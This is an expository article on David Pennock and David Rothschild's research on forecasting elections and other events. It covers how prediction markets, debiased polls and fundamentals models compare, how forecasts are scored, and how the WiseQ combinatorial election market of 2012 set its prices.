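# David Pennock and David Rothschild on prediction markets, polls and election forecasting

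## The two researchers and three ways to forecast an election

David Pennock, a computer scientist, and David Rothschild, an economist, study how to forecast elections and other events, mainly with prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as the event's probability. Pennock and Rothschild worked together at Yahoo! Research and, from 2012, at Microsoft Research in New York. They compared prediction markets with polls and statistical models, and built markets of their own.

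Pennock and Rothschild did only part of this work together. Rothschild (2019), *David Rothschild's CV*, lists one paper they wrote by themselves, on contradictory market prices, and one they wrote with Miroslav Dudík and Sébastien Lahaie, on a market in combinations of election results. Rothschild compared polls and markets in the 2008 elections by himself, and Pennock worked with other colleagues on a similar comparison for football and films.

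### Careers

Pennock came to the subject as a market designer. He studied physics at Duke, took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan and worked at NEC's American laboratories before joining Yahoo!, according to the speaker's note for his talk *Combinatorial Betting*. At Yahoo! he designed the "dynamic pari-mutuel market", in which the winners split the pool, as at a racetrack, but share prices move with the betting and bettors can sell their shares early. By 2010 he led a group in New York and was running Predictalot, a game in which players could bet on almost any statement about a sports tournament. The American college basketball playoffs had 2 to the power 63 possible outcomes, as Pennock (2010) explained in *Implementing a 9.2 Quintillion Outcome Prediction Market*.

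Rothschild earned degrees in civil engineering and history at Brown, spent three years running a firm that supplied campaign materials to Democratic candidates, then completed a doctorate in applied economics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School under the economist Justin Wolfers. He joined Yahoo! Research in May 2011. There he and Pennock started the Signal, a forecasting project that drew on betting markets, polls, Twitter and search trends, as *Yahoo Predicts U.S Political Winners* (2012) reported.

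Yahoo! laid off 2,000 people in April 2012, according to GeekWire. On 3 May, Microsoft opened a New York laboratory with fifteen researchers, most of them from Yahoo! Research. Pennock and Rothschild were both among the fifteen, and the laboratory's head, Jennifer Chayes, announced in *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!* that Pennock would be in charge of daily operations.

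Pennock has since left Microsoft Research. In January 2020 he became director of DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers University, where he is also a professor of computer science, according to his biography at the university's RAD Collaboratory. Rothschild is still at Microsoft Research in New York, as a senior principal researcher. His current CV lists the design of markets for AI agents first among his interests and survey methods soon after.

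### The contract and its price

Take a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, and suppose that it trades at $0.60. A trader who puts the candidate's chance at 70% stands to gain 40 cents with probability 0.7 and to lose 60 cents with probability 0.3:

0.7 × $0.40 − 0.3 × $0.60 = $0.10

So the trader buys. Someone who puts the chance at 50% can expect to make the same ten cents by selling, because the seller collects 60 cents now and pays out 50 cents on average. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) state this rule for a "risk-neutral" trader, who cares only about average profit, and describe the resulting price as approximately a consensus forecast.

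The word "approximately" is needed because real traders mind risk and some have far more money than others. Pennock's 2015 lecture *Prediction Markets* gives a simple case in which all traders follow the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A trader who believes the probability is p when the market price is m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth. The trader above, with p at 0.7 and m at 0.6, would stake a quarter. If everyone bets this way and takes the price as given, the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

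Suppose one trader has $3,000 and believes an outcome has a 50% chance, while another has $1,000 and believes it has a 90% chance. At a price of $0.60, the second trader spends $750 on 1,250 contracts, and the first spends $500 on 1,250 contracts for the opposite side at $0.40 each. The market clears at 60%, which is the average of their beliefs weighted by money, while the plain average is 70%. Whether the weighting improves the forecast depends on whether the traders with more money are also better informed.

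Chen and Pennock point out that a trader with private knowledge may release it slowly to make more profit, or may bluff by first trading the wrong way and then profiting from the correction. When there are few participants, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with. Fees and having money tied up until election day also distort prices slightly. A price of $0.60 is therefore decent but inexact evidence of a chance near 60%.

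### Polls and models

A voter-intention poll, the familiar kind, asks people whom they would vote for if the election were held today. Rothschild (2011), in *Forecasting*, compares polls with markets on four counts. The standard pollster draws a representative sample, asks about intentions, counts every answer equally and offers no reward for accuracy. Market participants are self-selected, trade on their expectations, have more influence if they stake more money and are paid if they are right. An expectation poll uses a pollster's sample but collects expectations, as a market does, by asking people who they think will win.

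Asking people who they expect to win helps, according to Rothschild's work with Wolfers, because each respondent has in effect already polled some friends and relatives. They estimated that one answer about expectations is about as informative as a poll of eleven voters. In 345 state-level presidential contests, the majority of respondents intended to vote for the eventual winner 239 times and expected that candidate to win 279 times. The majority's intentions and expectations differed in 83 contests, and the expectations were right in 63 of those.

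Asking people who they expect to win may mislead forecasters. About 71% of respondents expected their own candidate to win. Many psychologists would call this wishful thinking, but Rothschild sees it as a reasonable inference from limited information, since people's friends tend to vote as they do. In polls taken abroad more than 180 days before the vote, expectations correctly predicted the winner only 43% of the time, compared with 64% for voting intentions, though this comparison covers just twelve elections.

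A fundamentals model uses no polls of the race. At Yahoo!, Patrick Hummel and Rothschild built one that used linear regression to relate past state results to economic indicators, presidential approval, how long the governing party had held office and biographical facts about the candidates. It used only data available about nine months before the vote. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Wolfers defended the use of such crude models, saying that the United States holds a presidential election only every four years, so there have been too few to support a richer model.

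Polls of voting intentions and models of this kind produce vote shares, which Rothschild thinks are mostly the wrong quantity. He told Rob Knies of Microsoft Research in 2012 that George W. Bush had no less political capital after his very narrow win in 2000 than Ronald Reagan had after his landslide in 1984. People want to know a candidate's chance of winning, and calculating that from a poll lead requires knowing how wrong such leads tend to be.

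Suppose that a candidate leads by 4 points and that, at the same distance from election day, past leads have missed the final margin with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

Φ(lead ÷ standard deviation) = Φ(4 ÷ 4) ≈ 84%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Earlier in the campaign the standard deviation might be 8 points, and the same lead would then be worth only 69%. With a standard deviation of 2 points it would be worth 98%. The lead by itself doesn't settle the matter.

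Because a single poll is noisy, Rothschild averages the daily polls over time and then translates the average into a forecast (Rothschild 2015). The translation can include debiasing, which means correcting a raw poll or price for a systematic error found in past data. Incumbents, for instance, tend to do worse in polls around Labor Day than they do on election day. In a presidential race, the forecaster must do all this state by state, because the Electoral College decides the winner.

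A market on who will win doesn't need the conversion, because its contract already pays out if the candidate wins. But its prices have their own biases, and Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrects both polls and prices for bias before comparing them.

### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability into a grade once the result is known. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The quadratic score is minus the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score under either rule is zero.

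Take a forecast of 0.8. If the event happens, the log score is ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the quadratic score is −(1 − 0.8)² = −0.04. If it does not, the scores are ln 0.2 = −1.61 and −(0 − 0.8)² = −0.64. For comparison:

| Forecast | Log, event happens | Quadratic, event happens | Log, event fails | Quadratic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −1.61 | −0.64 |
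| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.98 |

The rules differ mainly in the last row. The quadratic score cannot fall below −1, while the log score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a quadratic score of −0.21 if they report 0.7, and a worse score of −0.22 if they exaggerate to 0.8.

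Calibration is a different test, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. About four in five of the events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance should occur. In his lecture, Pennock applies a simple version of this test to the ten Republican contests of "Super Tuesday" in March 2012. The favourites' probabilities ranged from 57.1% for Rick Santorum in Tennessee to 99.6% for Mitt Romney in Massachusetts. They added up to 8.725 expected wins, and nine favourites won. For the 2015 Oscars, Rothschild's forecasts implied that 82% of the favourites would win, and 20 of 24 (83%) did.

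Good calibration is not enough by itself. A forecaster who gives each side in every football game a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which side is more likely to win. The log and quadratic scores penalise this because they also reward forecasts that move away from 50% in the right direction.

People usually grade the forecast from the night before the election, which Rothschild told Knies was "pretty darn worthless". He would rather grade forecasts made two months before the election, when someone could still act on them.

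### Why one election proves little

A candidate with an 80% chance of winning loses one time in five, so a single win or loss is weak evidence of whether the forecast was right. Counting the fifty states and the District of Columbia separately in a presidential election adds evidence, but less than 51 independent tests would.

Pennock warns on his slide about the number of possible state outcomes that they are "NOT independent". If the polls overstate one party nationally by three points, they will probably overstate it in Ohio, Michigan and Virginia on the same night, and every state where that party led by two points may flip at once. In the odds Pennock gives for the day after the first debate of 2012, Barack Obama had a 90% chance of re-election if he carried Ohio, and Romney had a 41% chance of beating him if Romney carried it. Some of that swing comes from Ohio's own electoral votes,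 and the rest arises because whatever decided Ohio would have moved other states as well.

By a standard formula, when n forecast errors all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. If the correlation is 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, ten swing states provide about as much information as 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent races.

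In February 2012, Hummel and Rothschild's model, which used no polls, correctly predicted the presidential winner in every state except Florida, which Obama won with 50.01% of the vote. Nate Silver, a statistician who averaged polls, got all fifty states right. On election night, the forecasts that Rothschild produced with Pennock and Dudík from polls and market prices missed only Florida, according to Chayes. Because all three methods were nearly perfect, the 2012 election gives almost no grounds for ranking them. Ranking them would require many elections, or many events of some other kind.

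### The shared question

Rothschild told Knies that he got into the field by thinking about polls and prediction markets and what one learns from each. Pennock approaches the same comparison as an engineer. People in most markets trade because they want the goods, but Chen and Pennock argue that trade in a prediction market is only a way of collecting information, so the market has to be justified by comparison with polling and modelling.

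He does not assume that it always will. To forecast only the national winner, he told Communications of the ACM, a small model with a few variables "is the right way to go". He saw a need for more complex methods for questions such as whether the same party would win both Ohio and Pennsylvania. He, Rothschild and their colleagues built WiseQ, the 2012 market in combinations of election results, for questions of this kind. The two men thus share an interest in when a market is more informative than a poll and how to build a more informative market.

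## Markets against polls and models: the 2008 elections, football and films

A July poll records how people would vote in July, while a market price in July is a bet on the November result. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2008) therefore argued, in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, that comparing the two directly is unfair to polls. When they converted the polls into forecasts of the result, those forecasts were more accurate than prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa.

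Rothschild agreed that polls need correcting, but replied that prices also have a systematic error, which Erikson and Wlezien had not corrected. His study of the 2008 elections corrected both polls and prices. It also used 74 races rather than a handful of national elections, 50 for a state's presidential electors and 24 for the Senate, and followed them over the last 130 days of the campaign. The prices came from Intrade, an Irish betting exchange.

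### The two corrections

Polls exaggerate early leads and understate the eventual vote of the incumbent party. Rothschild cites the political scientist James Campbell, who compared early-September polls with the results of presidential elections from 1952 to 1996. A candidate of the incumbent party who polled 47% could expect 50% of the vote, and each point above or below 47% in the polls changed the expected vote by only 0.55 of a point. A candidate of the incumbent party polling 40% in September should therefore expect about 46%.

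Rothschild's correction has the same form. He drew a trend line through a state's polls to get the candidate's current share, P, and then estimated the final share, V, as

V = α + βP

where α makes up for the bias against incumbents and β shrinks the lead. He estimated both numbers separately for each day before the election, using earlier elections only, and turned the expected share into a chance of winning with a bell curve.

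Intrade's prices had a "favourite-longshot bias", which means that likely winners were too cheap and unlikely ones too dear. Because of fees and tied-up money, someone who is 95% sure of a candidate two months before the vote may pay only 85 cents for a $1 contract. Some bettors also simply like long shots. Rothschild used a correction that the economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz had estimated from presidential betting between 1880 and 2004:

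probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula leaves a price of $0.50 unchanged and moves every other price further from it, so a price of $0.85 becomes a probability of about 96%.

### The 2008 races

Intrade's uncorrected prices were on average slightly less accurate than the forecasts on Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight, which debiased polls in its own way. In the first half of the period, the prices had somewhat smaller errors than the poll-based forecasts, though the difference was not statistically significant. They avoided big mistakes in uncertain races but fell behind as more races became safe, because a price of 85 cents on a near-certain winner adds to the error every day.

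In the presidential races, debiased prices had significantly smaller squared errors than the poll-based forecasts for much of the summer, and they were still slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight at the end. After the Republican convention in early September, both Intrade and FiveThirtyEight swung much too far towards the Republicans in a few states, and Rothschild's simpler poll forecast was more accurate than either for a while. In the Senate races there was no significant difference.

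Rothschild also tested how much each source would contribute to a blend of the two. He ran a regression that predicted the winner from both forecasts at once, and let it choose the weights:

| Forecasts included | Weight on debiased polls | Weight on debiased Intrade |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Before Labor Day | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Uncertain races only | 0.36 | 1.15 |

"Uncertain" excludes cases in which both forecasts put the race above 90%. The weight on Intrade was statistically significant in every row, while the weight on polls was significant only in the first. FiveThirtyEight did better against Intrade than the polls did. Over all dates, the regression gave FiveThirtyEight a weight of 0.85 and Intrade 0.98. Before Labor Day, there were too few FiveThirtyEight forecasts to distinguish the two at the usual 5% level.

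### How much the corrections matter

The ranking by accuracy depends on the correction to prices, since FiveThirtyEight beat the raw prices and lost to the debiased ones. At least Rothschild did not tune the figure of 1.64 to the races he was grading. With hindsight, a much stronger correction of 2.72 would have suited 2008 best:

| Intrade price | Probability with 1.64 | Probability with 2.72 |
|---|---|---|
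| $0.60 | 66% | 75% |
| $0.75 | 87% | 97% |
| $0.85 | 96% | 99.8% |

Nobody could have known this before the election, and anyone who adopted 2.72 afterwards would have been taking a large risk. Rothschild (2015), in *Combining forecasts for elections*, re-estimated the number from state races between 2004 and 2010 and got 1.67.

The finding about information does not depend on debiasing the prices. Debiasing multiplies Φ⁻¹(price) by a constant, and the regression estimates its own multiplier, so raw prices would fit the results equally well. Intrade's raw prices therefore contained information that the poll forecasts lacked, even if a reader who treated those prices as probabilities would have done slightly better with FiveThirtyEight.

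A more serious reason for doubt is that all 74 races took place in one year. Seven of the nine that finished within five points went to the Democrat or to the party out of office, so any forecast that happened to lean that way gained accuracy in many states at once. Rothschild therefore treats his margins of error as a lower bound. In his later sample of 202 races over four election years, debiased prices were only slightly more accurate than debiased polls. The difference was significant for some periods early in the campaign, but after Labor Day the errors were very similar.

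Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, studied a longer history of national elections and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that betting markets were good predictors before scientific polling existed, but that once polls were available, prices added nothing to them. Rothschild objects that they were predicting the national vote share, which is the wrong test for a market on who will win, because a candidate who is certain to win trades near $1 whether the margin will be five points or ten. His own formula for predicting vote shares gave prices almost no weight by election day, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They also agree about the end of the campaign, when, as Wlezien wrote in a message quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Prediction Markets and Polls* (2012), prices basically follow the polls. He added that they did so even in 1948,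 when the polls were wrong.

### Football, baseball and films

Sport offers far more events to forecast than politics. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared markets with polls and models on more than 7,000 professional football games, almost 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Pennock and his three co-authors, all at Yahoo! Research, wanted to know how large the market's advantage was, since earlier researchers had mostly asked only which method was most accurate.

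For football they used two markets, the Las Vegas bookmakers and the exchange TradeSports, and two polls. Unlike voter-intention polls, both polls asked for probabilities. For the first, in each of 15 weeks of the 2008 season, they paid 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, three cents per answer. The workers estimated how likely one team was to beat the other and said whether they felt confident, and the forecast was the plain average of the confident answers. Nobody checked whether the workers knew anything about football. The second poll came from Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes that graded entrants by the quadratic score. It supplied 1.4 million predictions on 2,017 games.

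The models were very simple. A baseline gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, which is how often home teams had won over 31 years. The "win-loss" model adjusted this for the two teams' results in their last 16 games:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's winning rate − visitors' winning rate) ÷ 2

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visiting team has won 8 of its last 16, the forecast is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ 2, or about 70%.

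| Method | Root mean squared error | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| TradeSports | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Probability Sports | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Win-loss model | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Mechanical Turk poll | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well a method separates likely wins from unlikely ones, so higher is better. The Mechanical Turk workers separated the two well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, which debiasing might have corrected.

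The markets missed the final margin by an average of 13.3 points. Probability Sports missed by 0.1 points more, and the win-loss model by 0.4 points more, or 3%. Goel and colleagues suspected that the differences between methods were small in football because the league works to keep its teams evenly matched, so they looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The baseline did worse in these games, but the win-loss model's error was still close to that of Las Vegas, at 13.5 points against 13.2.

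In baseball, where enthusiasts collect enormous amounts of data, the market and the win-loss model both had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for a forecast that gave each team an even chance in every game.

A simple model predicted films' opening-weekend takings almost as well as a market did, even though films differ from one another much more than ball games do. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where players trade shares in films with play money. The model used only the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened. On a logarithmic scale, the market's error was 0.65 and the model's was 0.69, which correspond to typical misses by factors of about 1.9 and 2.0. Predicting the same average takings for every film gave an error of 1.90, or a factor of nearly seven.

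In both football and films, a few simple facts accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The football baseline missed by 14.5 points. Adding the two teams' win-loss records cut that to 13.7, and everything else that Las Vegas bettors knew about injuries, tactics and the weather cut it only to 13.3. For films, the numbers of screens and searches reduced the error by about 97% as much as the market did.

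### Why the results differ

Markets came first in both studies, the one on elections and the one on football and films. The studies differ on how much that lead matters, and much of the difference comes from timing and the supply of public data. The film forecasts were made the day before release and the football forecasts in the days before a game, when anyone could look up the teams' records. Rothschild's markets had their clearest advantage in summer, when public data were scarce. In his later sample, only 41 of 102 Senate races had any polls 130 days before the vote, compared with 86 on the last day. Once polls were plentiful, the market's lead in elections was small too.

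The market's advantage also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Goel and colleagues compared the markets with models built on past results. Rothschild's poll forecast for 2008 used the current race's polls and a correction, but no data on the economy or the president's popularity. He argues by elimination that the market's advantage must have come from better raw information, such as rumours, news too recent for the polls and traders' sense of what would happen next. Some of that information may have been ordinary economic and political data that a model could have used just as well.

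How much a small gain is worth depends on the decision. Goel and colleagues accept that a few per cent matters to a gambler who bets on thousands of games, but doubt that it would change a company's choice about launching a product, which it makes once and with many other sources of error. That is reasonable, but percentages of total error make forecasts look more alike than they are, because most of the error in football is luck that no method can remove. If the market's forecast already includes everything in the model's, the average squared gap between the two forecasts is the difference between their squared errors:

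13.7² − 13.3² ≈ 10.8

The square root is about 3.3 points. In an evenly matched game, a shift of that size moves a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. A campaign dividing money among a dozen states could use that kind of information.

Markets also react faster. In 1995, the price of Colin Powell's contract for the 1996 Republican nomination fell within minutes of his scheduling a press conference, because traders guessed he would withdraw. Goel and colleagues suspect that few decisions need such speed. Rothschild values it more, because a price that moves during a debate lets researchers separate the debate's effect from that of events later in the week.

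### Combining the sources

If each source contains information the others lack, a forecaster should use them all. Rothschild already had polls and market prices, and the fundamentals model he built with Patrick Hummel gave him a third source.

Hummel and Rothschild's model in *Fundamental Models for Forecasting Elections* relies mostly on a state's past vote. Each point by which the state was more Democratic than the country four years earlier adds 0.68 of a point to the Democrat's expected share. An extra point of growth in the state's personal income over five quarters adds 0.26 of a point for the president's party, and that party loses about 1.6 points after eight years in the White House. Income growth predicted votes better than the unemployment level did. Hummel and Rothschild left out national economic figures, which improved the model's fit to past elections but made its predictions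 worse because presidential approval already reflected them.

To test the model, they removed one election at a time, re-estimated the model from the others and predicted the missing year. For the elections from 1980 to 2008, it picked the right winner in 88% of states, with a median error of 3.0 points in the vote share. The February 2012 forecast, which gave Obama 303 electoral votes and got only Florida wrong, was much more accurate, with a median error of 1.6 points. Hummel told Communications of the ACM that of 23 polling organisations with state forecasts on the eve of the election, only one had an average error below 1.6 points. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a median, unlike an average, ignores the size of the worst misses.

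Luck also played a part. According to The Fiscal Times' *Two Economists Say All Signs Point to Obama*, Rothschild had warned that Virginia, Ohio and New Hampshire were each within a few points of going the other way. Without their combined 35 electoral votes, Obama would have had 268, two short of a majority.

Rothschild's combined forecast converts fundamentals, polls and market prices into separate probabilities of winning, applies Φ⁻¹ to each, takes a weighted average and converts the result back with Φ. The three weights are equal 130 days before the election. The weight on fundamentals then falls linearly to zero on election day, when polls and prices each have a weight of one half. Halfway through this period, the weights are one sixth for fundamentals and five twelfths each for polls and prices. If the probabilities at that point are 60% from fundamentals, 80% from polls and 70% from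 the market, the combined forecast is about 73%.

Rothschild deliberately rounded these weights because a few correlated elections provide too little data for a finely tuned formula. In *Combining forecasts*, Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) recommend equal weights throughout, citing an old finding that more sophisticated schemes seldom beat a plain average. Rothschild's weights are close to equal, except that he drops fundamentals as better information arrives.

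Rothschild found that polls added information to market prices, although in theory they should add none, because traders can read them. He suggests that trading was sometimes too thin, or that some traders wanted to hedge other investments or influence the campaign. The weights in the combined forecast were set without data from 2012. That year, polls were more accurate than prices for about 30 days early in the campaign, and prices were more accurate for about 45 days from late summer. A forecaster relying on one source would have had no way of knowing when to switch, but the combined forecast stayed close to whichever was better.

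Rothschild's website PredictWise published forecasts of this kind. During the 2012 campaign, the site updated its combined forecast every few minutes, using the average of prices on Intrade and the larger exchange Betfair where both had a market. The forecast drew more than a million page views between the start of October and election day.

### Asking people who will win

Some of a market's accuracy may come from its traders' focus on who will win and not from the money, and an expectation poll could get that part without a market. Rothschild and Wolfers tested this on state presidential races by converting the share of people who expected a Democratic win, x, into a forecast of the Democrat's vote share:

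vote share = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(x)

If two thirds of respondents expect the Democrat to win, the forecast is that the Democrat will get about 56% of the vote. Over 311 races, these forecasts had a root mean squared error of 8.9 points, compared with 15.1 for the same people's voting intentions. The best blend of the two put more than 90% of the weight on expectations.

The samples were tiny, however, averaging 38 people per state. An intention poll of that size has a sampling error of about eight points, compared with less than two for a normal poll of 1,000 people. Rothschild and Wolfers acknowledge that expectations help most in small samples, so the gain over a good modern poll is probably smaller. Expectations were also steadier than intentions. During the Republican primaries for 2012, Mitt Romney trailed five different rivals in turn in polls of voting intentions, but he was consistently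 the likely winner in polls of expectations.

Expectations vary less than intentions between young and old or men and women, so an unrepresentative sample distorts them less. But forecasts based on intentions can still be accurate with such a sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues questioned 345,858 users of Microsoft's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign. The respondents were 93% male, and their raw answers pointed to a Romney landslide. The researchers divided them into 176,256 groups by sex, age, state, past vote and other traits, used a statistical model to estimate support in each, and reweighted the groups to match the 2008 electorate. Their estimate on the day before the election was 0.6 points from the result. This was one election, and the method requires a good deal of information about each respondent.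 In a follow-up, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in polls came from changes in which party's supporters were answering, and little from people changing their minds.

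## WiseQ, the 2012 market in combinations of election results

The polls, prices and models discussed so far give a probability for each race but not for combinations of races. If a candidate has a 50% chance in each of Florida and Ohio, the chance of winning both is 25% if the two results are independent and 50% if they always go together. A combinatorial prediction market can estimate that chance because people bet on combinations of events and the operator links the prices of those bets.

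Pennock and Rothschild built such a market for the 2012 elections with Miroslav Dudík and Sébastien Lahaie. Pennock (2012) presented the project as a game of "fantasy politics" in a talk that May, *The Wisdom of Crowds, Delivered to the Masses*. The team launched it as WiseQ. A trader could bet that Mitt Romney would carry Ohio but lose the presidency, or that the economy would add fewer than 100,000 jobs in October and Romney would win.

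### What separate markets miss

An ordinary exchange can list combinations as separate contracts. During the Republican primaries, Intrade offered both "Romney to win Iowa" and "Romney to sweep the first five primaries", including Iowa. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* that nothing in Intrade's system stopped the sweep from costing more than Iowa alone, even though a sweep could not be more likely than a win in Iowa. Good news for Romney in Iowa might raise one price but not the other until a trader noticed. That trader would profit from arithmetic, which a computer does better, rather than from knowledge about Iowa.

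An exchange also has to find someone to take the other side of each bet, and few people will want the opposite of a particular bet on five states. WiseQ therefore used a market maker, a program that quotes a price for every contract and always takes the other side of the trade.

The ideal market maker would store a probability for every possible outcome and price a bet by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in which it pays. This is easy for ten states, which have 1,024 possible outcomes, but the fifty states and the District of Columbia have 2^51, or about 2.25 quadrillion. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock could not run this market maker for more than 20 states.

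Pennock and other colleagues had proved that calculating exact prices under the standard rule is "#P-hard", even if traders may bet only on pairs of events. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Pennock's earlier basketball game, Predictalot, instead estimated its prices from random samples of outcomes, but such prices fluctuate and make the operator's losses harder to control.

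### How WiseQ set its prices

WiseQ had a small, separate market for each question, such as which party would win Florida. Each used the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Someone who buys s shares at a starting price of p pays

cost = b ln(p·e^(s/b) + 1 − p)

and each share pays one point if the prediction comes true. The number b is the liquidity parameter, which fixes how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

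The Democrats opened at 0.51 in Florida. With b at 500, its value for most of October, 100 shares at that price cost

500 × ln(0.51 × e^0.2 + 0.49) ≈ 53.5 points

and the purchase lifts the price to

(0.51 × e^0.2) ÷ (0.51 × e^0.2 + 0.49) ≈ 0.56

The buyer gains 46.5 points if the Democrats win Florida and loses 53.5 if they do not. The operator of this one market can lose at most 500 × ln(1/0.49), or about 357 points, however much people trade.

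Now add a market in the combined result in Florida and Ohio, and suppose that the Democrats stand at 0.60 in Ohio. The operator has to choose opening prices for four combinations. WiseQ's designers used a blend of two extremes, one in which the states are independent and one in which they are as closely linked as their separate prices allow. Halfway between the two, the prices are:

| | Democrats win Ohio | Republicans win Ohio | Total |
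|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win Florida | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Republicans win Florida | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The purchase above raises the Florida price to 0.56, but the two combinations in which the Democrats win Florida still add up to 0.51. Anyone could buy both combinations for 0.51, sell Florida for 0.56 and keep the difference whatever happened. Such a riskless profit is an arbitrage. To prevent it, the designers imposed a linear constraint, an equation that the prices have to satisfy:

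Florida Democratic = both Democratic + Florida Democratic and Ohio Republican

When a trade breaks the equation, the program makes the arbitrage trade itself. It sells Florida and buys the two combinations until both sides equal about 0.535. The combinations now imply 0.61 for the Democrats in Ohio, but the price in the Ohio market is still 0.60, so the program corrects that too. After a few rounds, Florida settles at about 0.534 and Ohio at 0.605, so the bet on Florida has raised the price in Ohio although nobody has traded there.

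The repair also moves Florida's own price about halfway back. Each additional combination that includes Florida makes that price harder to move, because the program has to move all their prices together.

WiseQ had many other constraints. The price of each possible number of Democratic wins in the Midwest had to fit the prices of the individual states. The price of a bet that one party would win an unbroken chain of states from Mexico to Canada, plus the price of a bet that the other party would win a chain from the Atlantic to the Pacific, could not exceed 1, because either chain would block the other. Some families of constraints are too large to list, so the program searched for the ones that current prices violated. By the end it had 20,983 constraints on 17,222 contracts. Quotes still came almost instantly, because the program corrected prices in a separate step after each trade.

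Before the election, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock tested the method on more than 300,000 probability estimates that about 16,000 people had given in a 2008 survey. They turned each estimate into a simulated trader with a fixed budget. In tests covering ten states, where the ideal market maker could also run, the constrained market maker matched it closely and beat unlinked markets except at the smallest budgets. It also beat unlinked markets in tests covering all fifty states, and its advantage grew with the budgets. When a trader with a large budget pushed one price too far, the constraints pulled it back, while in an unlinked market the price stayed wrong until somebody corrected it.

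### The 2012 trial

WiseQ ran from 16 September to election day, 6 November. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues report in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* that 680 people signed up and 437 of them made a total of 3,137 trades. Each participant had 1,400 points of play money, and the only reward was a place on the leaderboard. The median trader made four purchases.

Traders placed 514 distinct bets, 261 of which attracted only one trader. On an exchange, most of those 261 would probably have had no one to take the other side. Just over a third of the traders bet on combinations of presidential results, but these combinations drew far fewer points than simple questions did. The national winner drew 43,663 points and Florida 26,034, while the most popular combination, Democratic wins in both Virginia and Wisconsin, drew 1,900.

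Most players made moderate gains, some lost their whole stake, and there was no cluster of huge winners. Play money might have tempted people to gamble everything on long shots in the hope of topping the leaderboard, which would have left a few huge winners and many players with nothing. The average daily profit fell to about zero by 10 October, as it should if the early traders had already corrected the worst prices.

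Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ every four hours with PredictWise, Rothschild's combination of polls, market prices and fundamentals. On the log score, WiseQ was more accurate for most of the period in the 51 presidential races and slightly less accurate in the 33 Senate races. Both were too cautious about fairly safe races, since favourites they gave a 70% or 80% chance won more often than that. In closer races WiseQ was reasonably well calibrated. The two forecasts were not fully independent, because WiseQ traders could look at PredictWise before betting.

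The more distinctive test covered pairs of states. The 51 contests form 1,275 pairs with four possible results each, or 5,100 outcomes. PredictWise had no forecasts for pairs, so Dudík and colleagues derived them by two rules. One treated the states as independent. The other ranked the states by Obama's chances and assumed that he would win a state only if he also won every state above it. If Obama had a 55% chance in one state and 40% in another, the rules would give:

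| Result | Independence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Obama wins both | 22% | 40% |
| Obama wins only the first | 33% | 15% |
| Obama wins only the second | 18% | 0% |
| Obama wins neither | 27% | 45% |

Ranking was consistently more accurate than independence, and WiseQ beat both by a wider margin than in the single races. The traders were only partly responsible for WiseQ's advantage. They placed 514 distinct bets of all kinds, so at least 761 of the 1,275 pairs had no direct bet. Prices for those pairs came from the designers' opening blend and from adjustments that the constraints carried over from other bets.

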